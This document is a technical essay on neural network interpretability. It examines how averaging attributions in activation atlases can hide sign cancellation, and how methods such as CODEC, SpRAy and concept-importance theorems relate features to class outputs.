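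Some researchers average absolute values for this reason. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimate the effects of a language model's components over many pairs of prompts, then use the estimates to decide which components to test directly. They drop the signs before averaging because an important component whose effects cancelled might otherwise never be tested. They measure how much the true effects cancel as one minus the coherence ratio, which is 0.91 for the first feature above. Dropping the signs would not suit class labels, because a feature that lowered the fireboat logit by 2 in every picture would score the same as one that raised it by 2.

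Cancelling can also be useful. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a variant of integrated gradients in which contributions with opposite signs along the path cancel. The sign usually stays the same along the path for the object in a picture but tends to alternate for the background, so the background fades. In tests on ImageNet, the areas this variant highlighted overlapped better with the object than those highlighted by the version without cancelling, but the version without cancelling did better on another localisation score. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages explanations from three different models of the same data and lists as an advantage that the average penalises features whose signs strongly disagree.

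Both papers combine several estimates for one input, so a sign that keeps flipping is a reason to doubt the estimate. But an atlas combines attributions from different pictures, and their signs can correctly differ. Windows above a hull can get a positive attribution to "fireboat" while windows in a building get a negative one. If these cancel in the average, real information about how the network uses windows is lost.

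Carter and colleagues warn that class labels mean little in early layers. Textures and other simple features do little to separate classes without context, so their average attributions are tiny and the choice of top class is "fairly arbitrary". They also write that the attribution vectors themselves are small in these layers because they have no consistent effect on the output. But inconsistency makes the average small, not the individual vectors. A texture with a weak effect everywhere could have the same average as one with strong but opposite effects in different pictures, and the atlas shows only the average. The coherence ratio would help distinguish these cases, because it would be near 0 if the attributions cancelled and nearer 1 if they were small but mostly agreed.

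We would also expect arbitrary labels from picking the highest of 1,000 averages. Suppose a texture has no average effect on any class, but its attributions to each class vary from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 1. With 2,500 activations in the cell, each class's mean would typically differ from zero by 1/√2,500 = 0.02. If the classes vary independently, the highest of 1,000 such means will be about 0.065. The cell would get its class label by chance, and would probably get a different one with another million pictures. Even in mixed4c, where most of the labels are sensible, Carter and colleagues found them "somewhat chaotic" in some areas of the map.

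### What to report beside the mean

The coherence ratio cannot detect every kind of disagreement. In the ten-picture example, the windows' attribution to "fireboat" is zero in eight pictures and positive in the other two, so nothing cancels and the ratio is 1. The standard deviation and the share of positive attributions do show the disagreement.

| Attributions to one class | Mean | Coherence ratio | Standard deviation | Positive |
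|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −2, 2, −3, 1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.14 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 in two pictures, 0 in eight | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 of 10 |

Only the middle row justifies saying that the feature supports the class without mentioning context.

We can also calculate the ratio for whole attribution vectors, using each vector's length as its size. This picks up some of the disagreement between classes. In the ten pictures, the average vector (0.4, 1.0) has a length of 1.08. The individual vectors have a length of 2 in seven pictures and 0 in three, so their average length is 1.4 and the ratio is 0.77. The ratio is below 1 because the windows support different classes in different pictures, but it still looks more reassuring than the table of surroundings.

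Counting positive and negative effects is simple. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) replaced some of a language model's internal activations and measured the effect on 82 test items. The effect was positive for 27 items and negative for 55, a split that the average alone would not show. Because always guessing "negative" would be right 67 per cent of the time, the study adds an accuracy measure for predictions that gives both signs equal weight. It also acknowledges that turning to signs after the average has failed to show an effect changes the question. Anyone labelling features would do well to choose the statistics before looking at the results.

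The smaller the group, the more likely its label is due to chance. Suppose, as in the example, that windows appear with water in 20 per cent of all pictures and with a road in 50 per cent. In a random draw of ten pictures, "streetcar" would fail to come out ahead of "fireboat" about 16 per cent of the time. With 2,500 pictures, this would practically never happen. The atlas has an option to draw cells larger when they contain more activations, which gives a rough idea of group size but doesn't show the spread or the signs.

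The median attribution to "fireboat" in the ten pictures is 0, which describes the typical picture better than the mean of 0.4 but doesn't reflect the two pictures where windows matter. Researchers face the same problem when they combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of a whole model. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) cites earlier work arguing that the choice of aggregation function affects how well the combined explanation performs.

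### The average attribution is not the attribution of the average

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a method in which the class labels come from the average of the attribution vectors. Because the atlas puts a picture of the mean activation next to each label, readers may naturally take the label as the class that this activation supports. The caption of the main atlas encourages this reading by describing the labels as an approximation of the effect of the average activation vectors on the logits. The average attribution and the effect of the average activation are the same at mixed5b but can differ at earlier layers.

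Two pictures show how. In the first, the windows have an activation of 1.2 and the water 0.8. Their sum of 2.0 is above the threshold of 1.5, so the gradient is 2 and the windows' attribution to "fireboat" is 2.4. In the second, the windows have an activation of 0.6 and there is no water, so the sum is below the threshold and both the gradient and the attribution are 0. The windows' average attribution across the two pictures is 1.2.

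The average window activation is 0.9, and its attribution depends on the context. With the average amount of water, 0.4, the sum is 1.3, which is below the threshold, so the attribution is 0. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient instead gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The three answers for the same two pictures are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.

The difference between 1.2 and 0.9 follows from a general identity for each channel:

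mean of (activation × gradient) = mean activation × mean gradient + covariance of activation and gradient.

The covariance is positive when the feature tends to be stronger in pictures where the class score is more sensitive to it. In the example, the activations lie 0.3 above and below their mean and the gradients lie 1 above and below theirs, so the covariance is 0.3. At mixed5b, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the covariance is zero and the caption matches the method.

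The average attribution summarises the sampled pictures better than an attribution computed at the mean activation, because it uses each activation's gradient from its own context. The mean activation may not correspond to any real picture. But the calculation doesn't support reading a label as a property of the visualised icon, and the more the gradients vary, the weaker that reading becomes.

### Choices that can change a label

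The sampled pictures determine which contexts the average covers and in what proportions. Carter and colleagues took theirs from the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognise. They judged that 100,000 activations, rather than a million, were often enough to cover the range of activations, but a label that depends on a rare context may need more. Choosing one random position per picture also favours things that take up more of the picture. A patch of sky that covers half of a picture is ten times as likely to contribute an activation as a porthole that covers a twentieth.

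Cell size matters for the same reason as bar width in a histogram. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong size can hide important features in the averages. A cell that is too large can even get a label that neither of its parts would have had. Suppose two neighbouring cells contain equal numbers of activations for round fruit. One has a mean attribution of 1.0 to "lemon" and 0.7 to "fig", and the other has 1.0 to "orange" and 0.7 to "fig". Merging them lowers "lemon" and "orange" to 0.5 each but leaves "fig" at 0.7, so the larger cell gets the label "fig".

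A finer grid would separate the lemons from the oranges, but it would leave fewer activations in each cell. A million activations average 2,500 per cell on a 20 × 20 grid and about ten on a 320 × 320 grid. *Simple Activation Atlas* uses 100,000 activations on a 20 × 20 grid, an average of 250 per cell, and leaves out any cell with ten or fewer.

Another kind of mixing remains whatever grid is used. The map groups activations by their 512 numbers, which may contain little or no information about the rest of the picture. If windows above water and windows above a road produce the same activation vector, they will always land in the same cell. Separating them requires information from outside that vector, such as the attributions. The attribution atlas in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) arranges images by their attribution vectors.

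The projection also affects which activations are grouped together. UMAP and t-SNE, an older algorithm, are both reasonable ways to flatten the activations, but they can give different results, and both are sensitive to their settings. The code in *Simple Activation Atlas* sets no fixed seed for the random steps in UMAP, so two runs on the same activations may put some of them in different cells. The code also moves outlying points to the border of the map, where activations with little in common can end up together.

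The same code compares activation vectors by angle alone, so it treats two vectors with the same proportions as identical even if one is ten times as strong. With the same gradient, the stronger one has ten times the attribution, so a few strong activations can decide the label of a cell that consists mostly of weak ones. If nine activations each have an attribution of 0.1 to "menu" and one has 3 to "web site", the means are 0.09 and 0.3, and the label is "web site".

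Clustering activations in their original high-dimensional space would avoid first reducing them to two dimensions. *TopoAct* (2019) groups 300,000 activation vectors this way, draws the groups as a network of linked nodes, and shows the number of activations in each. Carter and colleagues also tried several clustering methods, including k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups around their centres, and DBSCAN, which finds densely filled regions. They accept that the centres of such clusters are close to activations the network produces, which isn't guaranteed for cells on a two-dimensional map.

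They still preferred the grid, because the pictures made from the cluster centres looked worse and were harder to interpret, and because a grid lets the user zoom. These are good reasons to use a grid for visualisation, but they don't test the class labels, since a cluster with a worse picture may affect the output more coherently than a grid cell with a better one. Comparing the coherence ratios of grid cells and clusters of similar size would be a first test, and would need only data that the procedure already produces.

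### Atlases of a single class

A full atlas labels each cell only with its top class, so a class that always comes second never appears. Carter and colleagues offer two ways around this. In the simpler one, the user picks a class and the map sets each activation's opacity by how much it contributes to that class, so activations that contribute very little or count against it become transparent.

The other is a class activation atlas, which leaves out the irrelevant activations and makes a new map of the rest. For these smaller sets, t-SNE generally gave better results than UMAP, possibly because the data are much sparser. The map depends on how the user selects the activations. Filtering by rank keeps an activation only if it supports the chosen class more than any other, while filtering by magnitude keeps any activation with a large attribution to the class, even if it supports another class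 more. The following made-up values for "snorkel" show how the two filters differ with a magnitude threshold of 1.

| Activation | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Kept by rank | Kept by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving mask | 2.0 | 1.1 | yes | yes |
| Open water | 0.3 | 0.2 | yes | no |
| Fish | 1.5 | 2.5 | no | yes |

The rank filter can find weak background features such as the water, but it misses the fish, which often appear with snorkelers and contribute strongly to "snorkel" but even more to another class. In mixed4d, it would also leave the windows out of a fireboat atlas because they support "streetcar" more than "fireboat", while the magnitude filter keeps them.

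To compare two similar classes, such as "snorkel" and "scuba diver", Carter and colleagues use the magnitude filter and then arrange the activations by the difference between their attributions to the two classes. This difference reflects what the network's choice between the classes depends on more closely than either attribution alone. The idea for the baseball patch described earlier came from this kind of comparison.

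Both filters work on individual activations, before averaging. In the ten-picture example, the windows in the two water pictures have an attribution of 2 to "fireboat" and 0 to "streetcar", so they pass either filter and appear in the fireboat atlas, while the windows in the other eight pictures do not. The class atlas recovers a link that the averaged label hid, but it also makes it look as if windows always support "fireboat". A high magnitude threshold guarantees that every activation left on the map has a positive attribution to the class, so their coherence ratio for that class is 1 whatever the network does with similar activations elsewhere. It also favours activations whose attributions are too high by chance, because they are more likely to pass. To find out how often windows really support "fireboat", a user has to go back to the full set and count the windows that the filter removed.

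## Should features be grouped by what they detect or by what they contribute?

An activation atlas puts windows above water and windows above a road in the same cell if their activation vectors are alike. Grouping activations by attribution would separate them. It would also group features that look nothing alike, such as a mast and a jet of water, if they affect the classes in the same way.

### Activations, gradients or attributions

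*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* discusses this choice in terms of matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by adding up a few simple patterns. The table has a row for each position in one picture and a column for each channel, and each pattern picks out positions and channels that belong together. Patterns fitted to the activations describe what the network detected, those fitted to the gradients describe what would change its output, and those fitted to the attributions describe what produced the output it gave.

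Some made-up values for "fireboat" show how far these can differ.

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, top | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows, left | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Windows, right | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Water, right | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Factorising the activations has to reproduce the sky first, and it treats the windows on the two sides as the same thing. Factorising the gradients gives most of the weight to water on the right, which isn't in the picture but would raise the score fastest. Factorising the attributions leaves only the windows, with opposite signs on the two sides.

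The article's diagrams use activations and a version of the technique that allows no negative numbers in the patterns. This suits activations after a ReLU, which are never negative, and the groups seemed more independent and meaningful than those made without the restriction. Attributions can be positive or negative, so the same algorithm would need the two kinds in separate tables. The article does use attribution to make the groups in one layer fit those in the next. It divides each activation according to its attribution to the later groups, which tends to split a channel between groups when its attributions differ from place to place.

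### Patterns that recur across pictures

Such groups apply to only one picture. Melander and colleagues use a method called CODEC (contribution decomposition) to look for groups of channels that act together in many pictures. They ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures through ResNet-50 and calculated integrated gradients of the highest logit with respect to the hidden units in 16 blocks, using ten points on the path. This took about four hours on one graphics card.

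They then summed each channel's contributions over all positions, which gave each picture a contribution vector with one entry per channel. They used a single logit per picture because contributions to each of the 1,000 logits would have produced about 100 billion numbers for the last block alone.

For the next step, they kept only the positive contributions. The formula in their supplement drops negative values after summing over positions, so the windows in the table above (+3 on the left, −3 on the right) would count as 0. Elsewhere in the supplement, they describe separating positive from negative values before the sum, in which case the windows would count as 3.

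A sparse autoencoder then finds the recurring patterns. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a code in which most entries are zero. Here it approximates each contribution vector c as

c ≈ z(1) × m(1) + z(2) × m(2) + …,

where each mode m is a fixed list of channel weights and each loading z is the strength of that mode in the picture. If windows and water contribute 0.5 each and road contributes nothing, a mode with the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 rebuilds the vector with a loading of 1. The autoencoder had three times as many modes as the layer had channels. On average it accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the contributions, and a second one trained on activations accounted for 84 per cent, so neither had a head start in the comparisons that follow.

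CODEC brings in classes only at the end. Melander and colleagues calculated the correlation between each mode's loadings and a list that has a 1 for every picture of a given class and a 0 for every other picture. CODEC therefore links modes to classes by correlation, whereas the label of an atlas cell comes from attributions to the class itself.

### How contributions change from layer to layer

Before looking for modes, the team compared contributions with activations at each depth. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which for n channels is

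(√n − Σ|c| / √Σc²) / (√n − 1).

The sparsity index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. Four channels with contributions of 3, 1, 0 and 0 have an index of 0.74. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, and they became sparser towards the output. Some of the difference between contributions and activations follows from the definition of a contribution, because with a baseline of zero, an inactive channel contributes nothing and an active channel may also contribute nothing.

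The balance of positive and negative contributions also changed with depth. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have equally large negative ones at others. This correlation weakened in later layers, where more channels contributed mainly in one direction. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both signs to cancel out the strong similarity between neighbouring parts of an image, as cells in the retina do. They did not test this, and noisy gradients that flip sign between positions could produce the same result. In either case, summing each channel's contributions across positions gives a poor summary of an early layer, because the positive and negative values offset each other.

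To measure dimensionality, they averaged the vectors of each class and counted the independent directions needed to cover 95 per cent of the variance between classes. This number increased with depth in the network and was higher for contributions than for activations, so the classes differed in more ways in what the channels contributed than in which channels fired.

### What the class correlations show

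Contribution modes correlated more strongly with classes than activation modes did, especially in the middle of the network, and more strongly than single channels did. Melander and colleagues counted a mode as linked to a class if the correlation exceeded 0.2, which is a low threshold. A mode that switched on for all 50 of a class's validation pictures and for 1,200 others would have a correlation of about 0.2.

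They stress that the autoencoder never saw the class labels, but the contributions already contain information about the network's prediction, because the prediction determines which logit they refer to. Suppose one feature has a weight of 2 for class A and 0 for class B, and another has a weight of 0 for A and 2 for B. If their activations on one picture are 1.00 and 0.99, A wins narrowly and the contributions are 2 and 0. If their activations on another picture are 0.99 and 1.00, B wins narrowly and the contributions are 0 and 2. The contributions are swapped even though the activations are almost identical. Since ResNet-50 usually predicts the correct class, some of the contributions' advantage in class correlation is built into the method.

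Melander and colleagues' test of a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, gives a better reason to distrust these correlations. The activation modes had the higher class correlations, but removing their main channels in the deeper half of the network hurt other classes more than the target class. Removing the channels of contribution modes hurt mainly the target class. The activation modes clearly failed the test, although it was small, with six trials of ten classes per layer and ten pictures per class.

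Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this kind of failure is a general risk. Suppose the windows and hull features always fire equally strongly in the data. The scores 2 × windows, 2 × hull and windows + hull are then equal on every picture, so correlations cannot distinguish them. But removing the windows feature when its activation is 1 lowers the first score by 2, the second by 0 and the third by 1. Gradients do distinguish the three scores, because they come from the network's own calculation.

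The same paper tests this on features of language models. When removing a single feature changed the output, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. A regression of the output on the feature's activation did so in 17 to 35 per cent. This is worse than chance, probably in part because the regression used only the last position of the text and so predicted no change for features that were active elsewhere.

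### Is a contribution a cause?

Contributions are estimates, so Melander and colleagues go too far in calling them a direct causal measure. In the windows-and-water example, integrated gradients gave the windows a contribution only half as large as the effect of removing them. The evidence that the estimates are good comes from the ablations.

The team took the mode most correlated with a target class, ranked its channels by weight, and either removed the top channels or kept only those. They then compared accuracy on that class with accuracy on another class chosen at random. The roughly 2 per cent of channels whose removal was so damaging for "black widow" came from the two modes most correlated with that class. Across many classes, the team could destroy accuracy on the target class by removing fewer channels when they used contribution modes rather than activation modes. The effect of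 removal rose sharply between blocks 6 and 7. Removing the channels of all dog-related modes in blocks 12 to 15 left the network unable to classify the broader category of dogs, with little damage elsewhere.

This is good evidence that contributions identify the channels a class depends on. But it tests a whole group of channels at once, so it provides little evidence about the size of any one contribution. The comparison was also with activation modes rather than a simple ranking of channels by their average contribution to the class, so it doesn't show that the autoencoder adds anything beyond that ranking. For "panda", the best mode had a correlation of only 0.6 with the average contributions, so ranking channels by the mode could well select different ones.

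The preservation tests are weaker evidence. With only the "black widow" channels left, the network still recognised black widows and failed on everything else. But a network that answered "black widow" to every picture would produce the same result. To rule this out, one would have to count how often the reduced network gives that answer to other pictures.

### Only the winning class

CODEC calculates contributions only to the top logit, so it cannot show whether a feature helps a rival class more. Suppose again that windows add 1 to the fireboat logit and 2 to the streetcar logit in a picture that the network labels "fireboat". CODEC records +1. If the target were the fireboat logit minus the streetcar logit, the contribution would be −1, because the windows reduce fireboat's lead over streetcar. When the network misclassifies a picture, the contributions refer to the wrongly predicted class,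 while the correlation uses the true one.

Melander and colleagues also measured contributions to the difference between the top two logits. These were about as sparse as before, and the autoencoder accounted for more than 85 per cent of their variance in the four layers analysed. They report no ablations for this version, even though it comes closer to what decides the label.

### Separating what excites from what inhibits

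CODEC's modes leave out negative contributions. The attribution atlas in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* keeps them, and its target can be a hidden feature as well as a logit. Keeping them distinguishes two ways a feature can be inactive. Either nothing in the previous layer affects it, or some channels add, for example, 5 to it while others subtract 5. The paper therefore records the sum of the positive attributions and the sum of the negative ones for each picture, and calls a picture "tense" when both are large.

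Some tense pictures for a curve detector in mixed3b contained one curve that excited the detector and another, elsewhere, that inhibited it. In other tense pictures, some channels excited the detector while different channels inhibited it at the same position, which a heat map cannot explain.

To build the atlas, the method takes 100,000 ImageNet training pictures and calculates an attribution vector for each, using activation times gradient from the channels of an earlier layer to the chosen feature. It keeps the 10,000 pictures with the largest vectors, whether the attributions are positive or negative, and uses UMAP to place pictures that affect the feature through similar channels close together. A grid then divides the map, as in an activation atlas, and a program draws an icon for each cell from its average attribution vector.

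Grouping before averaging helps here because if two kinds of picture excite the feature through different channels, they go into different cells and are not averaged together. However, the program ignores the signs in the data when it draws the icons, so exciting and inhibiting patterns can both appear, and the viewer cannot tell from the icon which is which.

Tension can also mislead. Networks probably store more features than they have channels, so features share channels and interfere with one another, which is called superposition. The paper shows the effect of this in small networks that compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden units, each input had attributions only to its own output. With fewer units, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the excitation and inhibition roughly cancelled.

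Something similar may happen in InceptionV1. In its deeper layers, different features had their largest attributions on many of the same images, although the images that activated them most were nearly all different. An atlas of a deep feature may therefore include images that aren't really related to that feature.

### Several strategies within one class

A class can have more than one typical pattern of contributions, in which case its average describes none of them. The oldest method of looking for such patterns is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019).

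SpRAy starts from heat maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards and divides each unit's share, or relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they supplied. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs supplied 3 and 1, they get 6 and 2. SpRAy then compares all the heat maps of a class, links similar ones in a graph, and cuts the graph where the links are weakest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates SpRAy with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, where a classifier could learn to rely on colour or on shape.

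Clustering the heat maps for recordings of the video games *Breakout* and *Video Pinball* isolated phases of play that were harder to see when clustering the game frames themselves. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to larger collections by passing its intermediate results to t-SNE or UMAP. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies it to brain scans and averages the heat maps within each cluster, which avoids much of the cancelling that averaging over the whole class would cause.

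Heat maps suit evidence that stays in one place, like a brain region or a watermark in a corner. They work less well for a cat that can appear anywhere, because two heat maps with the cat in different places barely overlap. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, therefore describe each picture by a vector of the relevance of hidden features. They fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions, or bell curves in many dimensions, to the vectors of each class. The centre of each distribution is a prototype, a typical way the network arrives at that class.

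For ImageNet's "carton" class, the main prototype relied most on a grey watermark in Chinese characters. Another cluster, far from this prototype, consisted of pictures of cats in cartons, and the network used cat features to raise their carton score. When more prototypes were allowed, one of them represented these pictures. Averaging over all carton images would have reduced the effect to a small positive contribution from some cat channels.

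The same paper is one of the few to compare relevances and activations directly. These are its results for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 20 ImageNet classes, averaged over several layers.

| Measure | Relevance | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: fall in the logit when the prototype's top features are removed | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| Stability: similarity of prototypes from different parts of the data | 90.6 | 98.8 |
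| Coverage: new pictures matched to the right one of eight related classes | 66.5 | 41.6 |
| Outlier detection: recognising pictures of other classes | 78.8 | 60.8 |

Relevances are far better at telling classes apart, which is partly to be expected because they depend on the class they are calculated for. Only the first row involves changing the network, and relevances have just a modest advantage there. Activation times gradient did exactly as well as relevance propagation on that row. Using more prototypes per class improved coverage but made the prototypes less stable, and it did not significantly improve faithfulness. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends the approach to networks that outline objects or draw boxes around them. The method compares each new prediction with the nearest prototype and flags the prediction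 if it is unusual.

Dreyer's method PURE takes the 100 pictures that activate a neuron most and groups them by which channels of the layer below contributed to that activation. One neuron in ResNet-50 split into a lipstick detector and a boar detector. The groups looked more uniform than those from clustering activations, which also reflect whatever else is in the picture. But visual uniformity was the only test, and both halves of a neuron still feed the next layer through the same weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) similarly divides features of a language model by their connections, and finds an average of 4.5 clusters per feature in one layer and fewer than three in each of two later layers. It notes that such counts depend on the clustering settings.

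### Using both

Some methods take account of detection and contribution together. Ordinary principal component analysis looks for the direction in which activations vary most, so a strong but useless sky feature can come first. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) looks instead for the direction u that maximises the average of

(u · a) × (u · c),

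where a is the activation vector and c describes how the output responds to it. The sky drops out because the output doesn't respond to it. For a single channel, though, this quantity is just the average attribution, so a feature whose effects cancel across pictures drops out as well.

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) use gradients as well as activation size to decide which features a sparse autoencoder keeps for each input. An ordinary sparse autoencoder uses only activation size and tends to neglect weak activations that have strong effects. At the same sparsity, the gradient-based version's reconstructions preserved the original network's behaviour better.

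In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) measured how far the two kinds of grouping disagree. They had a language model answer each of 300 ambiguous questions 500 times, then clustered the answers by meaning and by attribution. Answers in the same cluster could be similar in meaning but differ in attribution, or the reverse. Their method had the lowest combined error in 94 per cent of settings, but the comparison favoured it because it minimises a weighted sum of both kinds of error, while the rival methods minimised only one.

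A simpler combination for an activation atlas would be to keep the cells and group the attribution vectors inside each one. The ten window activations from the previous section would then split into three groups. Placing a new picture in one of these groups would require calculating its attributions first.

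## Why do attributions become less certain further from the output?

In the penultimate layer, a feature's contribution to a class is simple arithmetic. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations there, plus a constant:

logit(c) = w(1, c) × h(1) + w(2, c) × h(2) + … + b(c).

The logit's gradient with respect to a unit is that unit's weight w for every image, so activation times gradient equals h × w, where h is the unit's activation. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline average this constant gradient, so they also equal h × w. Ablating the unit to zero removes h × w from the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged.

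In the windows-and-water example, windows and water each have an activation of 1 and feed a combined unit, whose activation is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1.5) = 0.5. This unit has a weight of 2 for "fireboat", so all three methods give it a contribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole score. One layer earlier, the three methods give the windows different contributions of 2, 0.5 and 1.

The weights are fixed and the activations are never negative, so a channel in the penultimate layer can't support a class in one picture and count against it in another. If it contributes to a class, its coherence ratio for that class is 1. But the user still has to choose a baseline. If the combined unit's activation is typically 0.3 and the user treats that value as the unit's absence, its contribution is only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

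### What the optimality theorems prove

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, turned this agreement between methods into two theorems. They work with concepts rather than single channels. An algorithm finds a few directions v in activation space that approximately rebuild each activation vector a,

a ≈ u(1) × v(1) + u(2) × v(2) + …,

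where u is the strength of each concept in the picture. In the penultimate layer, the logit of the rebuilt vector is again a weighted sum, this time of the concept strengths.

To judge how well a method scores the importance of concepts, Fel and colleagues adapt three measures that other researchers had devised for pixels.

- Deletion: remove the concepts one at a time, starting with the highest score, and plot the output after each removal. A smaller area under the curve is better.
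- Insertion: start with no concepts and add them one at a time, again starting with the highest score. A larger area is better.
- μFidelity: remove random groups of a fixed size, and calculate the correlation between the sum of a group's scores and the fall in the output. The best possible value is 1.

A made-up picture shows how they work.

| Concept | Strength | Weight for "fireboat" | Contribution |
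|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Windows | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sky | 2 | −1 | −2 |

Without the constant, the fireboat logit is 2. Deleting the concepts in order of contribution takes it to −1, then −2, then 0. Ranking them by weight alone deletes the windows first and takes the logit to 1, then −2, then 0, which is a higher curve. Inserting the concepts in the same orders gives logits of 3, 4 and 2 for the contributions and 1, 4 and 2 for the weights. When two concepts are removed at a time, μFidelity is 1 for the contributions and 0.74 for the weights.

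According to the theorems, four methods achieve the best possible result on all three measures in the penultimate layer. They are activation times gradient, integrated gradients, ablation (which the paper calls occlusion) and RISE, which averages the output over many random partial removals that leave the concept in question fully present.

The paper proves the result for deletion and insertion using matroids, mathematical structures in which always taking the best next item leads to the best overall choice. When the logit is a plain sum of contributions, the output after n deletions is the original logit minus the n contributions removed, so it is lowest when those are the n largest. Deleting concepts from largest contribution to smallest meets this condition for every n, which keeps the whole curve as low as possible. The same reasoning applies in reverse to insertion. Any other score that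 ranks the concepts in the same order does equally well.

In μFidelity, removing a group of concepts lowers the output by exactly the sum of their contributions. If the scores equal the contributions, the measure correlates a quantity with itself. RISE scores are half the contribution plus a constant that is the same for every concept. Because all groups are the same size, the constants add the same amount to each group's total and don't affect the correlation. The paper's appendix also gives integrated gradients scores as half the contribution, which looks like a mistake because a constant gradient averages to itself, but halving every score wouldn't change any of the results.

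Some methods don't give a concept's contribution even in this layer. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return only the weight, as in the example. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added, returns 0 for every concept. Sobol indices measure how much of the output's variation a concept causes. In a weighted sum, they are proportional to the squared contribution, so a contribution of −2 gets the same score as one of 2.

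### What the theorems leave open

The proof holds whichever directions serve as concepts. A random mixture of windows, fur and lemon peel would also get an optimal score, whether or not the mixture means anything to a person, because the score correctly predicts the effect of removing it.

The theorems also apply to the rebuilt activations rather than the originals. In ResNet-50's penultimate layer, Fel and colleagues report a relative error of 0.54 for concepts from principal component analysis (PCA), 0.57 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. On the usual definition of relative error, the part left out was more than half as long as the activation vector. That part can also affect the logit, but its effect is not attributed to any concept. The concepts also depend on which pictures they are extracted from, and the PCA concepts changed far more than the others when Fel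 and colleagues used different subsets.

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested whether concepts help a user predict the answers of text classifiers, with a language model acting as the user. The model received a description of the important concepts, in some settings with worked examples, and then guessed the classifier's answers to new texts. The team used the penultimate layer and activation times gradient, citing the μFidelity theorem. Over all settings with GPT-4o-mini as the user, concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, while those from PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation.

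The importance scores had the same guarantee in every case, so the differences must have come from the concepts and how well a few words could describe them. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. But *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that heat maps of important image regions were similarly disappointing in practice and were of little use to real users in complex cases.

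### What each further layer adds

Fel and colleagues stress that their proof holds only in the penultimate layer. One layer earlier, an activation reaches the logit through the units in between, and their ReLUs determine which of them pass it on. Grabska-Barwińska writes out the resulting weight of unit j for class c:

effective weight(j, c) = Σ over active units k of w(j, k) × w(k, c).

Suppose a windows unit feeds a hull unit and a building unit with a weight of 1 each, and these feed the "fireboat" output with weights of 3 and −2. The learned weights are fixed, but the effective weight of the windows is 3 if only the hull unit is active, −2 if only the building unit is, and 1 if both are. With ten units between the windows unit and the output, there are up to 1,024 combinations of active units, and each can give the windows a different effective weight.

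Attributions become less certain as the calculation after the feature departs further from a weighted sum. Depth alone doesn't cause this, because a hundred-layer network without thresholds would still compute a weighted sum, and attributions would be exact in every layer. Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods they tested agreed on a very shallow classifier of film reviews, in which each word contributed almost independently of the others. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a pixel's effect.

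In InceptionV1, the number of thresholds grows quickly with distance from the output. This table shows how many there are along the longest route through each later block. It also includes the max-pooling steps between blocks that shrink the grid of positions, but not the smaller pooling steps inside the blocks.

| Layer | Blocks still to come | ReLUs on the longest route | Max-pooling steps between blocks |
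|---|---|---|---|
| mixed5b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mixed5a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| mixed4d | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| mixed4c | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| mixed3b | 7 | 14 | 2 |

Thresholds make features interact, so one number per feature can't predict the effect of removing features in every possible combination. Ten features already form 1,023 combinations. Ancona and colleagues showed the consequence of these interactions when they covered parts of a picture with grey squares and measured the change in the output. The resulting heat maps depended on the size of the squares and highlighted the main subject only when the squares were large.

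A threshold can also switch a gradient off abruptly. Suppose the windows feature in the toy network is 0.8 and the water feature is 0.71. Their sum of 1.51 is just above the threshold, so activation times gradient attributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the windows. If the water feature drops to 0.69, that attribution falls to 0, even though the score only falls from 0.02 to 0. Integrated gradients and ablation also barely change, so this instability comes from relying on the gradient at a single point.

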